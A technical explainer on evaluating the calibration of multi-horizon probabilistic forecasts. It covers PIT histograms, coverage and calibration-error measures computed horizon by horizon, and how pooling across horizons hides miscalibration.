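# Checking the calibration of multi-horizon forecasts one horizon at a time

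## What calibration means when a forecast covers several periods

A multi-horizon forecast gives probabilities for several future periods at once, such as rainfall on each of the next ten days or inflation in each of the next twelve months. The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts in this form, as "fan charts", since 1997. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) contrasts this practice with the sparser information from other central banks. A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with how often the outcomes occur. It can be calibrated for next month but not for the month a year away, so an evaluator has to check each horizon.

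### A twelve-month inflation forecast

Suppose that at the end of December an economist forecasts year-over-year inflation for each month of the coming year. For each month, she gives an interval that she believes has an 80% probability of containing inflation. Her interval is 2.0% to 3.0% for January and 0.1% to 4.9% for the following December. The end of December, when she makes the forecast using only what she knows then, is the *forecast origin*. Each month she forecasts is a *target period*. The *horizon*, written h, is the number of periods from the origin to the target period, so h is 1 for January and 12 for the following December.

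Every interval is based on a probability distribution. A *predictive quantile* is the value below which that distribution places a given probability. For December, her 10% quantile is 0.1% and her 90% quantile is 4.9%. The interval between them has a *nominal level* of 80%, the share of outcomes that such intervals should capture. Their *coverage* is the share they actually capture. She is *overconfident* if her 80% intervals are too narrow and capture, say, only 60% of outcomes, and *underconfident* if they are too wide and capture, say, 95%.

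Checking an interval shows only whether the outcome fell inside it. The *probability integral transform*, or PIT, keeps more of the information. It is the probability that the forecast gave to a value at or below the one observed. Suppose her distributions are normal and centred on 2.5%, and inflation comes out at 3.5% in both January and December. The PIT is about 0.995 for January, far out in the upper tail, and about 0.70 for December, which is unremarkable. Over many forecasts, the PITs of a calibrated forecaster spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a tenth of outcomes should fall below the 10% quantile, another tenth between the 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, show that a histogram of PITs is U-shaped if the distributions are too narrow, hump-shaped if they are too wide, and sloped if they are biased.

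### Calibration at a fixed horizon

No single outcome can show that an 80% interval was wrong, since one outcome in five should fall outside it. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, therefore defined calibration over a long run of forecasts. It should rain on 30% of the days to which a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and 75% of his 75% temperature intervals should contain the actual temperature. Machete (2012), in *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*, points out that calibration is therefore a property of the forecasting system and cannot be assessed from one forecast.

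When each forecast covers twelve months, there is a choice about which forecasts to line up in a series. If the economist repeats her exercise every month, the target periods look like this:

| Forecast origin | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | … | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December | January | February | March | … | December |
| End of January | February | March | April | … | January |
| End of February | March | April | May | … | February |

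She publishes a row at a time. Calibration at horizon h is a property of a column. To check her twelve-month-ahead intervals, the evaluator takes every forecast in the last column, waits for the outcomes, and counts. Write $q_{t,h}(\tau)$ for the τ-quantile that she issues at origin t for the period h steps later, and $y_{t+h}$ for the outcome. With h held fixed, she is calibrated if, over a large number N of origins,

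$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}\{\,y_{t+h} \le q_{t,h}(\tau)\,\} \approx \tau \quad \text{for every } \tau \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The indicator **1** equals one when the outcome lies at or below the quantile and zero otherwise, so the left side is the share of outcomes at or below the τ-quantile. For continuous distributions, the condition is equivalent to evenly spread PITs.

The twelve outcomes in a row come from a single forecast and share one year's history. A jump in energy prices in March can push inflation out of its interval for months, and a quiet year can keep it inside throughout, whatever the quality of the forecaster. A column takes much longer to fill than a row, which is complete within a year. Grob and colleagues had 470 monthly forecasts for the United States, from 1986 to 2025, and slightly fewer at the longer horizons.

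Grob and colleagues use a stricter definition from earlier work by Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel. They call a series of forecasts calibrated at horizon h if each PIT is uniform *given* all the PITs at least h periods older, which the forecaster could already have computed at the origin. If those PITs help to predict whether the next outcome will land high or low, the forecaster has not used all the available information, and the forecasts are not calibrated even if misses occur at the right rate over forty years. The definition puts no such condition on PITs less than h periods apart, because the forecasts behind them overlap.

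On either definition, calibration is a separate property at each of the forecaster's twelve horizons, and she can be calibrated at one but not at another. She forecasts every December twelve times, once from each of the twelve months before it. Her intervals may be calibrated when she makes them in November and much too narrow when she makes them a year ahead. Grob and colleagues tested several models on US inflation, including the distributional random forest. Its forecasts were clearly overdispersed one month ahead, but their sequential test found no evidence of miscalibration at six or twelve months.

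The same separation works for very different kinds of forecasting software. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) covers models pretrained on many time series that can forecast new ones without further training. Some output the parameters of a distribution, some output a set of quantiles, and some output only simulated future paths. An evaluator can recover a predictive distribution for each step h from any of these outputs, which is all the definition above requires.

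### Accuracy, interval width and calibration

Lower accuracy at longer horizons does not by itself make forecasts less calibrated, though readers often assume it does. Accuracy nearly always falls with horizon. In Grob and colleagues' US results, all nine models had larger errors at each longer horizon. For the ARIMA(1,1,0) model, which predicts the next change in inflation from the last one, the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) rose from 0.36 percentage points one month ahead to 1.87 twelve months ahead.

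A forecaster who knows that her errors grow with the horizon can keep her coverage constant by widening her intervals by the right amount. The table below illustrates this for the ARIMA errors, assuming for simplicity that they are normal with mean zero. The last column shows what her coverage would be if she kept the one-month width at every horizon.

| Horizon (months) | Typical error (percentage points) | Half-width of a calibrated 80% interval | Coverage with the one-month width |
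|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 42% |
| 6 | 1.25 | 1.61 | 29% |
| 12 | 1.87 | 2.40 | 20% |

A forecast can therefore become five times less accurate and still be perfectly calibrated at all four horizons, but if its intervals don't widen, the same loss of accuracy can reduce the coverage of an 80% interval to 20%. Intervals that do widen can still be miscalibrated, because they can widen too slowly or too fast. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) adds that errors can differ across horizons in bias as well as in size, particularly after a series changes its behaviour. Bias puts an interval in the wrong place, so it misses too often even when its width is right.

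Two models can be about equally accurate but differ greatly in calibration. At twelve months, the error for US inflation was 1.87 for the ARIMA model and 1.93 for a Bayesian vector autoregression under one common choice of prior. The vector autoregression forecasts inflation jointly with some twenty other economic series. Grob and colleagues measured the evidence against calibration by an e-value, which averages at most one if the forecasts are calibrated, and they treated a value of about 100 as a clear rejection. The highest e-value was 6 for the ARIMA model and above 10<sup>31</sup> for the vector autoregression. The vector autoregression's forecast distributions were too narrow, and the problem worsened as the horizon grew.

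For one-month forecasts, the ARIMA model's e-value had peaked at about 18,000, so the evidence against the model weakened as its errors grew. This does not necessarily mean that its calibration improved, because the test loses power at long horizons. But it does show that larger errors do not always bring stronger evidence of miscalibration.

### Calibration without sharpness

A forecaster can easily be calibrated at all twelve horizons by ignoring new data and issuing inflation's long-run distribution for every month, from every origin. As long as that distribution is stable and he has it right, 80% of outcomes will fall inside his 80% intervals. Dawid had already noticed that a forecaster who always gives the long-term frequency of wet days as the chance of rain is calibrated, but that this doesn't make his forecasts good.

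The long-run forecaster lacks *sharpness*, which is how concentrated the forecast distribution is, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, measure the loss in a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. The long-run forecaster, whom they call "climatological", ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is how the outcomes are distributed overall.

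| | Ideal forecaster | Long-run forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Average width of 90% intervals | 3.29 | 4.65 |
| Continuous ranked probability score | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The forecasts differ in interval width and in continuous ranked probability score, but hardly in coverage. The score penalizes both poor calibration and lack of sharpness, so lower is better.

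The long-run forecaster's intervals are wider than necessary, by an amount that depends on the horizon. Suppose inflation keeps 90% of its deviation from its average from one month to the next and receives a monthly normal shock with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. An ideal forecaster's 80% interval then extends 0.38 points either side of the centre at one month and 0.85 points at twelve. The long-run forecaster's extends 0.88 points at both. Both forecasters have the right coverage at all twelve horizons, but the long-run forecaster's intervals are more than twice as wide as they need to be for next month and only about 4% too wide for a year ahead, when information from the forecast origin is of little use. Other calibrated forecasters use part of the available information, and their forecasts are sharper than the long-run forecaster's but less sharp than the ideal forecaster's.

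Real series are less well behaved than this one. In the US data, a rolling mean of past inflation, which is a rough practical version of the long-run forecast, was nearly as accurate as the ARIMA model by twelve months, with an error of 1.91 against 1.87, but it was clearly miscalibrated at every horizon. Past inflation is a safe guide to the long-run distribution only if that distribution doesn't change over time.

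### How the idea developed

Before calibration had its present name, Bross called it "validity" in 1953 and Saunders called it "reliability" in 1958, according to Machete. Meteorologists still say "reliability". Most of the early discussion concerned events that either happen or do not. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, extended calibration to forecasts of quantities by proposing to check the PIT, a transform that Gneiting and colleagues trace back at least to Pearson in 1933. Dawid combined this check with what he called the prequential principle, that one should judge a forecaster only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed. The same check therefore applies to a central bank's model and to a panel of experts.

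Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) showed in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* that no ranking of two incorrect forecasts can satisfy every user, because users with different loss functions care about different errors. The correct distribution, however, is at least as good as any other for every user, so it makes sense to test whether a forecast is correct. As a basis for such a test, they proved that the PITs of correct one-step-ahead forecasts are uniform and independent. For longer horizons, they only sketched an extension that allows for dependence between nearby forecasts.

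Their simulations also included a long-run forecaster. They generated 8,000 observations resembling financial returns, with calm and turbulent spells, estimated the overall distribution from the first half, and used it unchanged as the forecast throughout the second. The PIT histogram was almost perfect. Only the correlations between successive PITs revealed that the forecaster had missed the alternation of calm and turbulence.

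Even that clue is missing in the 2007 simulation, because the rounds are independent. The long-run forecaster's PITs are therefore independent as well as uniform, and no test on them can distinguish him from the ideal forecaster. Gneiting and colleagues also included a case adapted from the meteorologist Hamill, in which a chief forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student forecasts too high, one forecasts too low, and one gives too wide a distribution. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors offset each other so well that 89.5% of outcomes fall inside the 90% intervals.

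Gneiting and colleagues proposed maximising the sharpness of the forecast distributions, subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can produce narrow intervals by being overconfident. They conjectured that this goal is equivalent to seeking the ideal forecast, but they stated the conjecture loosely and gave examples in which a forecaster with uniform PITs has a smaller average variance than the ideal one. Machete objects to the usual measures of sharpness because a distribution with two tight peaks far apart is highly concentrated but still has a wide interval. He would measure sharpness by entropy instead.

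For the economist with her twelve intervals, the goal applies to each horizon separately. An 80% interval nearly five points wide may be as sharp as the available information allows for next December. Intervals that wide for January would almost never miss, so they would be miscalibrated, because 80% intervals should miss about one time in five.

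## Measuring calibration at one horizon

Checking one column of the economist's forecasts takes only simple arithmetic. Most mistakes happen earlier, in building the sample, where several common shortcuts create differences between horizons that have nothing to do with the forecaster.

### Building the sample

The standard method is rolling-origin evaluation. The evaluator starts at an early date, obtains forecasts for horizons 1 to H using only what was known then, moves the origin forward by a fixed step, and repeats until the data run out. If the model needs training, the evaluator trains it either on all the data before each origin or on a fixed-length window of them. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a comparison of ways to combine forecasts, used a test period of one full year so that seasonal swings would not distort the results.

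The evaluator should record each forecast's origin, horizon, target period and predictive quantiles in a table, with a column for the outcome. The origin should be when the forecast became available, which can be much later than its label suggests. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026) examines weather-based forecasts in electricity markets, which are labelled with the time the weather model started its run. The median delay between that time and publication was 5.78 hours for one configuration of the European weather centre's model and 6.73 hours for another. A forecast labelled six hours ahead may therefore reach its users just as the target period begins. Some values also change after publication, so the evaluator should store a copy of what users could see at the origin.

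Longer horizons have fewer completed forecasts. In an example from the R Project, the forecast origin moves from period 17 to period 24 of a short series, which gives eight one-step forecasts, seven two-step forecasts and six three-step forecasts. With 60 monthly origins and outcomes through the first month after the last origin, an evaluator can score 60 one-month forecasts but only 49 twelve-month forecasts.

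The forecasts still waiting for outcomes all come from the latest origins, so the horizons also cover different stretches of history. Stopping the origins earlier makes the counts equal but doesn't fix this. In the same example, origins 15 to 22 give eight forecasts at every horizon, but the one-step forecasts are about periods 16 to 23 and the three-step forecasts about periods 18 to 25. If something unusual happens in period 25, only the three-step forecasts will suffer for it. The solution is to choose the target periods first and then look up the forecasts of them:

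| Horizon | Targets with completed forecasts (origins 17 to 24) | Origins to use for targets 20 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 to 25 | 19 to 24 |
| 2 | 19 to 25 | 18 to 23 |
| 3 | 20 to 25 | 17 to 22 |

This leaves six forecasts at each horizon, covering the same six periods at every horizon. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) defines its test set this way. For example, its forecasts of period 313 come from origin 312 at h = 1 and from origin 301 at h = 12.

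The evaluator must also decide in advance which figure counts as the outcome, because statistical agencies revise many series for years. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, scored forecasts from a quarterly survey of economists against five versions of each outcome. For real output growth in the current quarter, the root mean squared error was 1.40 percentage points against the first release, 1.68 against the figure published one quarter later, and 1.87 against the one published nine quarters later. For inflation, the error stayed between 0.83 and 0.86.

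Revisions of that size can greatly change measured calibration. Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals for output growth capture exactly 80% of first-release figures, and her errors are normal with mean zero. The same intervals would capture only 66% of the figures published nine quarters later. Scoring against today's data is worse still, because older figures have been revised more times than recent ones, so the sample mixes several definitions of the outcome.

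*Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) proposes a protocol that defines the outcome as either the first release or the value in force a set number of days later, 180 by default. The evaluator scores a forecast only after that date. If the archive doesn't reach that far, the evaluator treats the outcome as missing and does not substitute a value from the latest download. Ahmed has run the protocol only on synthetic data. Ahmed also warns that restoring the old data does not fully protect a test of a pretrained model, since the model's weights may already contain information from later observations.

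Missing outcomes should drop out of the count at their horizon. Treating them as misses would make any forecaster look overconfident.

### Separating horizon from time of day

*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) compares 24 model configurations on 38 houses in Erbil, Iraq. Each configuration produces 30 daily forecasts from each of 48 origins, spaced seven days apart. Before computing any score, the code checks that every configuration covers the same combinations of house, origin and horizon, which is good practice. But every origin falls on a Sunday, so the one-day-ahead forecasts are always for a Monday and the five-day-ahead forecasts are always for a Friday, the main day of the weekend, when households use about 6% more electricity than average. If the five-day-ahead intervals missed too often, we couldn't tell whether the cause was the length of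 the horizon or the difficulty of predicting Fridays. The problem is probably small here because the weekly cycle is weak.

The hour of the day can matter much more. *Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories* (2019) found a strong daily cycle in the errors of all four daily runs of a weather model, with temperature hardest to predict around midday and easiest in the early morning. On a benchmark dataset of hourly traffic speeds, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* found that the coverage errors of the pretrained model Moirai-Small rose and fell with the hour of day being forecast, reaching 38 percentage points within a 48-hour forecast. If all forecasts start at the same hour, this pattern looks like a horizon effect when the errors are plotted against horizon.

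Staggering the origins separates the two. If a cycle lasts P periods and the origins are s periods apart, the forecasts at each horizon fall on P/gcd(s, P) different points of the cycle, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. With hourly data, the forecasts at a given horizon all fall on the same hour of the day if the origins are 24 hours apart, on four different hours if they are six hours apart, and on all 24 if they are 25 hours apart. In the Erbil study, spacing the origins eight days apart would have covered every day of the week at each horizon, but would have left about 42 origins instead of 48.

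Many forecasters publish only once a day, so they can't stagger their forecasts. In that case, the evaluator can compare horizons that fall at the same hour of the day, as the temperature study did with forecasts two and 26 hours ahead. The hour also matters when comparing two forecasting systems. The evaluation of the weather model *GraphCast* (2022) matched GraphCast's starting and target hours to those of the rival system where the archive allowed, because the rival's errors were smaller at some hours than at others.

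Grouping neighbouring horizons gives larger samples, and it is reasonable if each group covers the same hours or weekdays and the forecasts within a group err in the same direction and by a similar amount. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) meets the first condition by combining the forecasts for 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC on each day into one "lead day", so that day 3 and day 8 cover the same hours. The Erbil study instead reports the next day, days 1 to 7 and days 1 to 30. A problem confined to the fourth week would be hard to see in the last group, which also includes three better weeks. The evaluator should choose the groups before looking at the results.

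### Coverage and the PIT histogram

With the sample in place, let $N_h$ be the number of forecasts at horizon h. The coverage of the 80% interval is

$$\hat{C}_h = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}\{\,q_{t,h}(0.1) \le y_{t+h} \le q_{t,h}(0.9)\,\}.$$

Coverage should be reported with the average interval width. Over the first week in Erbil, the 80% intervals from a naive rule that repeats the last observed value contained 96% of outcomes and were 42.6 kWh wide on average. The 80% intervals from Chronos-2, a time series foundation model, contained 78% and were 16.7 kWh wide on average. The naive rule's intervals are far too wide, but a reader who assumes higher coverage is always better might prefer them.

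The PIT histogram can show why a coverage figure is wrong. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and compared them with several wrong forecasts. The shares below follow from the normal distribution.

| Forecast (mean, standard deviation) | Shape of the histogram | PITs in the lowest tenth | PITs in the highest tenth | Coverage of 80% intervals |
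|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.75 (too narrow) | U | 17% | 17% | 66% |
| 0, 2 (too wide) | Hump | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 0.5, 1 (too high) | Slopes down to the right | 22% | 4% | 75% |

The forecaster in the last row is biased, although she looks mildly overconfident if you check only coverage. Widening her intervals would therefore be the wrong correction. If her forecasts were too low, the histogram would slope up to the right.

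Forecast quantiles at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% divide the possible outcomes into ten ranges, and a histogram can show the share of outcomes that fell in each. Small samples make the histogram hard to read. In another simulation, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen fitted four kinds of distribution to normally distributed data. With 1,000 forecasts, only the worst of the four histograms looked clearly wrong, but with a million, two more did. With 150 forecasts and ten bars, a calibrated forecast should average about 15 outcomes per bar, but individual bars will often have 10 or 20, so four or five bars are a better choice.

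### Calibration error and its direction

A single number makes it easier to compare horizons. For each level τ, let $\hat{p}_h(\tau)$ be the share of outcomes at or below the τ-quantile at horizon h. The *signed coverage error* is

$$r_h(\tau) = \hat{p}_h(\tau) - \tau.$$

The *probabilistic calibration error*, or PCE, at horizon h is the average size of the signed errors over a set of Q levels:

$$\mathrm{PCE}_h = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \left|\, r_h(\tau_q)\,\right|.$$

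Suppose an evaluator has 150 forecasts made six steps ahead. Of the outcomes, 27 fall below the 10% quantile, 78 below the 50% quantile and 123 below the 90% quantile.

| Level | Outcomes below | Share | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 18% | +0.08 |
| 50% | 78 | 52% | +0.02 |
| 90% | 123 | 82% | −0.08 |

The PCE is (0.08 + 0.02 + 0.08)/3 = 0.06. The 80% interval captures the 96 outcomes between the outer quantiles, which is 64%, so its coverage is 16 points too low. The PCE is smaller than this shortfall because the shortfall is the sum of the 0.08 errors at the two outer quantiles, while the PCE averages those errors with the 0.02 error at the median.

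Calibration errors that are positive at low levels and negative at high ones mean that the forecasts are too narrow, because too many outcomes lie below the low quantile and too few below the high one. The opposite pattern means that they are too wide. If the errors are positive at every level, the quantiles are too high, and if they are negative at every level, the quantiles are too low. In the example, the forecasts are too narrow, but 27 outcomes fall below the low quantile and 27 above the high one, and the median is nearly right, so there is little bias. If the forecast errors are normally distributed, the intervals would have to be about 40% wider to capture 80% of outcomes.

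The signed error at the median is worth checking even when interval coverage is good. In an early run of the Erbil study, 57% of outcomes fell below the median given by two tree-based models. The models were trained to minimise squared error, which leads them to forecast the mean, and the mean lies above the median in a skewed series such as household consumption. Training them to minimise absolute error instead reduced the share to 51%.

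*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measures direction differently. Its "centered calibration error" subtracts the coverage of central intervals from their nominal level and averages the differences over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. The error is positive when the intervals contain too few outcomes, so the six-step forecaster's 80% interval contributes +0.16. The measure helps to spot overconfidence, but it treats misses above and below the interval alike, so a biased forecaster can get the same value as one that is only overconfident.

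With levels from 10% to 90%, the PCE runs from 0 to 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only if every outcome falls on the same side of all the quantiles. Adler and colleagues suggest, loosely, that values below 0.05 are much better than values above 0.15. Such thresholds depend on the levels chosen, because coverage errors tend to shrink towards the tails. The average error of Moirai-Base, a larger version of Moirai-Small, was 0.087 at the median and 0.010 at the 1% quantile. But an error of 0.010 at the 1% quantile can mean twice as many extreme outcomes as forecast. Evaluators should therefore use the same levels at every horizon and look at the tails separately. Even a calibrated forecaster has a PCE above zero in a finite sample, especially a small one.

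### Why CRPS and quantile loss cannot replace a calibration measure

Many benchmarks report only the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, and treat it as evidence of calibration. For a forecast with distribution function F and quantiles q(τ), the score is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau\big(y-q(\tau)\big)\,d\tau,$$

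where $\rho_\tau(u) = u\,(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\})$ is the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. The weighted quantile loss adds up the quantile losses at a few levels and divides them by the total size of the outcomes. These scores suit the ranking of forecasters, since the best expected score goes to whoever issues the true distribution. But a single total cannot separate poor calibration from lack of sharpness.

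CRPS is most easily confused with calibration error when comparing horizons. A calibrated normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected CRPS of σ/√π. If its errors were as large as the ARIMA model's for US inflation, such a forecast would have an expected CRPS of 0.20 at one month and 1.06 at twelve months, although its calibration error would be zero at both horizons.

CRPS is also only weakly sensitive to poor calibration. In the six-step example, with normal errors, the overly narrow intervals raise the expected CRPS by only about 2% compared with a calibrated forecaster with the same errors. A forecaster whose 80% intervals capture exactly 80% of outcomes, but whose errors are 3% larger, would score worse than the one with narrow intervals. Something similar happened in Erbil, where the neural network DeepAR had a better scaled CRPS over the first week than another neural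 network, the Temporal Fusion Transformer (0.553 against 0.564), but lower coverage (75% against 79%).

Adler and colleagues found a starker case when they tested five foundation models and two baselines on six datasets, including blood glucose readings taken every five minutes. On the glucose data, the weighted quantile loss closely followed the error of the point forecast and made ARIMA look like the best-calibrated model, although it was not the best by PCE. It is possible to isolate the part of a quantile score that is due to miscalibration, but that part is in the units of the outcome, so it is hard to compare between series of different scale.

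### Conditioning on the predicted value

A forecaster can have a small PCE at a horizon because errors in different situations offset each other. The evaluator can look for this by asking whether coverage depends on how high or low the forecast was. Forecasts have *quantile-conditioned calibration* at horizon h if

$$P\big(Y_h \le q_h(\tau) \,\big|\, q_h(\tau)\big) = \tau \quad \text{for every } \tau \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

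Across all forecasts with roughly the same 10% quantile, 10% of outcomes should fall below that quantile. This has to hold whether the quantile is high or low.

The simplest check is to sort the forecasts at one horizon by their predicted 10% quantile, divide them into fifths, and count the outcomes below the quantile in each fifth. Moirai-Small's hourly forecasts of air pollution had a PCE of only 0.032 on average over the horizons, but when the model predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When the forecasts were sorted separately within each horizon, the share below the quantile was 26% in the highest fifth and 2% in the lowest. Someone who used the 10% quantile as a cautious lower bound for pollution would have faced the stated risk on average, but nearly three times that risk during predicted peaks.

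For checking calibration at one horizon, sorting within each horizon works better than sorting across all horizons together. Low quantiles usually fall as forecasts widen at longer horizons, so sorting across all horizons partly sorts by horizon.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* found the same pattern in traffic forecasts from another model, Chronos-T5-Small. When the model predicted congestion, 29% of actual speeds exceeded its 90% quantile, instead of the expected 10%. The forecasts of pollution peaks and traffic jams were both too extreme, as pollution was often lower and traffic often faster than predicted.

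To summarise such errors in one number, the evaluator can replace the signed error in the PCE with its conditional version:

$$\mathrm{QCE}_h = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,P\big(Y_h \le q_h(\tau_q)\,\big|\,q_h(\tau_q)\big) - \tau_q\,\Big|.$$

Isotonic regression can estimate the unknown conditional probability without any choice of groups. The method sorts the forecasts by predicted quantile and marks each with 1 if the outcome fell at or below it and 0 otherwise. Wherever the marks decrease along the sorted list, it merges the neighbours and gives them their average, continuing until the values never decrease. The resulting measure is the average distance between these values and τ, which is never smaller than the PCE on the same sample. For the pollution forecasts, it averaged 0.071 over the horizons, more than twice the PCE.

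The method detects only coverage that rises with the predicted value. Suppose every outcome falls below the predicted median when the forecast is low, and none does when it is high. Merging then averages the coverage to 50%, so the estimated error is zero although the true error is 0.5. The estimate also includes noise, because the method uses the same data to fit the curve and measure the error. For datasets with 50 to 199 forecast windows, noise alone accounted for a difference of about 0.016 between this measure and the PCE, which matters for a sample of 150.

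Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) rank these requirements by strength in *Hierarchies of Calibration*. Quantile-conditioned calibration, which they call conditional exceedance probability calibration, implies uniform PITs, and uniform PITs imply correct coverage for every interval between two quantiles. The strongest requirement is that outcomes follow the forecast distribution given the entire forecast, which is very hard to check in practice for numerical outcomes. Sharpness still has to be checked separately, because the long-run forecaster passes even the quantile-conditioned check. His predicted quantile never varies, so conditioning on it changes nothing.

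### Outcomes with many exact zeros

All of these measures assume that an outcome almost never equals a predicted quantile exactly. This assumption fails for solar power at night, when every outcome is zero and a perfect forecast puts all its quantiles at zero. All outcomes then lie at or below every quantile, so the signed error is 1 − τ at each level τ. Over the levels from 10% to 90%, the PCE is 0.5, the worst possible value. If all forecasts start at noon, the twelve-hour horizon always falls at midnight and will look badly calibrated even if the forecasts are perfect.

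Partial cases are more common. In one dataset of demand for car parts, 79% of the outcomes are zero. A forecaster who always issued the dataset's exact distribution of outcomes would have a PCE of about 0.30, entirely because of the zeros.

One solution is to spread the PITs of the zeros out at random. Write F(y−) for the forecast probability of a value strictly below y, and draw U uniformly between 0 and 1. The randomised PIT is

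$$Z = F(y-) + U\,\big(F(y) - F(y-)\big).$$

If the forecast gives zero a probability of 0.79 and the outcome is zero, Z is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.79. For positive outcomes with a continuous distribution, Z is the ordinary PIT. Calibrated forecasts then give uniform values of Z again, so the evaluator can read the histogram as before. The calculation needs the forecast probability of zero, which can only be estimated roughly from a handful of quantiles. The result also varies a little between sets of random draws.

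Resin and colleagues also describe a check without randomness. It uses the share of outcomes strictly below the forecast quantile and the share at or below it, and the forecasts pass at level τ if τ lies between the two shares. This check is lenient when many outcomes are zero. If 79% of outcomes are zero and none are lower, a quantile forecast of zero passes at every level up to 79%.

The evaluator should not drop the zeros before scoring, because the forecaster did not know at the origin which outcomes would be zero. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen warn against scoring only extreme events for the same reason: choosing cases by their outcomes invalidates the usual measures and encourages forecasters to hedge. The evaluator may leave out night-time hours, which anyone can identify in advance, but has to keep the daytime hours in which the panels produced nothing.

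## Comparing the pooled result with the result at each horizon

An evaluator who has measured calibration at every horizon will often want a single figure. The easiest way to get one is to combine all the forecasts and calculate coverage regardless of horizon. This *pooled* figure can be perfect even when the forecasts are miscalibrated at every horizon.

### How errors cancel

Suppose a forecaster issues 80% intervals at four horizons, and the evaluator has 100 forecasts at each.

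| Horizon | Outcomes inside the interval | Coverage error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 of 100 | +12 |
| 2 | 84 of 100 | +4 |
| 3 | 76 of 100 | −4 |
| 4 | 68 of 100 | −12 |
| All together | 320 of 400 | 0 |

The pooled coverage is exactly the target of 80%, but coverage at the four horizons differs from that target by 8 points on average and by as much as 12. If the forecast errors are normal and centred on zero, the one-step intervals are 37% too wide and the four-step intervals are 22% too narrow. Nearly one in three outcomes falls outside the four-step interval, rather than the one in five that someone planning four steps ahead would expect.

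A modeller can easily produce this pattern by accident. If the intervals widen too slowly with the horizon, scaling them all until the pooled coverage reaches 80% will leave the near ones too wide and the far ones too narrow.

### Four summary figures

The same thing happens to the probabilistic calibration error, which uses quantiles instead of intervals. As before, $r_h(\tau)$ is the signed coverage error of the τ-quantile at horizon h. With H horizons and Q levels, the *pooled PCE* averages the signed errors over the horizons before taking absolute values:

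$$\mathrm{PCE}_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\big|\,\bar{r}(\tau_q)\,\big|, \qquad \text{where } \bar{r}(\tau) = \frac{r_1(\tau) + \dots + r_H(\tau)}{H}.$$

The *average PCE* takes absolute values at each horizon first, and the *worst-horizon PCE* is the largest of the horizon-wise errors:

$$\mathrm{PCE}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{PCE}_h, \qquad \mathrm{PCE}_{\max} = \max_h \mathrm{PCE}_h.$$

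The *horizon gap* is the error that pooling hides:

$$\Delta_H = \mathrm{PCE}_{\text{avg}} - \mathrm{PCE}_{\text{pool}}.$$

If the misses in the example fall equally above and below the intervals, the shares of outcomes below the 10% quantile are 4%, 8%, 12% and 16%. The signed errors at that level are therefore −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06, and the errors at the 90% level have the opposite signs. Over these two levels, the pooled PCE is 0, the average PCE is 0.04 and the worst-horizon PCE is 0.06. These are half the interval errors because each interval's error is split equally between its two ends.

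These definitions give every horizon equal weight. An evaluator who instead weights every forecast equally gives more weight to short horizons, which usually have more completed forecasts.

The pooled error can never exceed the average error. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so at every level

$$\left|\frac{1}{H}\sum_h r_h(\tau)\right| \le \frac{1}{H}\sum_h |r_h(\tau)|,$$

and averaging both sides over the levels gives $\mathrm{PCE}_{\text{pool}} \le \mathrm{PCE}_{\text{avg}}$. An average can't exceed its largest member either, so the worst-horizon PCE is at least as large as both.

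The size of the gap takes only a little more work. At a given level, let A be the sum of the positive errors over the horizons (over-coverage) and B the total size of the negative ones (under-coverage). The errors then have a total size of A + B, but their sum has a size of only |A − B|. The difference is

$$(A + B) - |A - B| = 2\min(A, B).$$

Dividing by H and averaging over the levels gives

$$\Delta_H = \frac{2}{QH}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\min(A_q, B_q).$$

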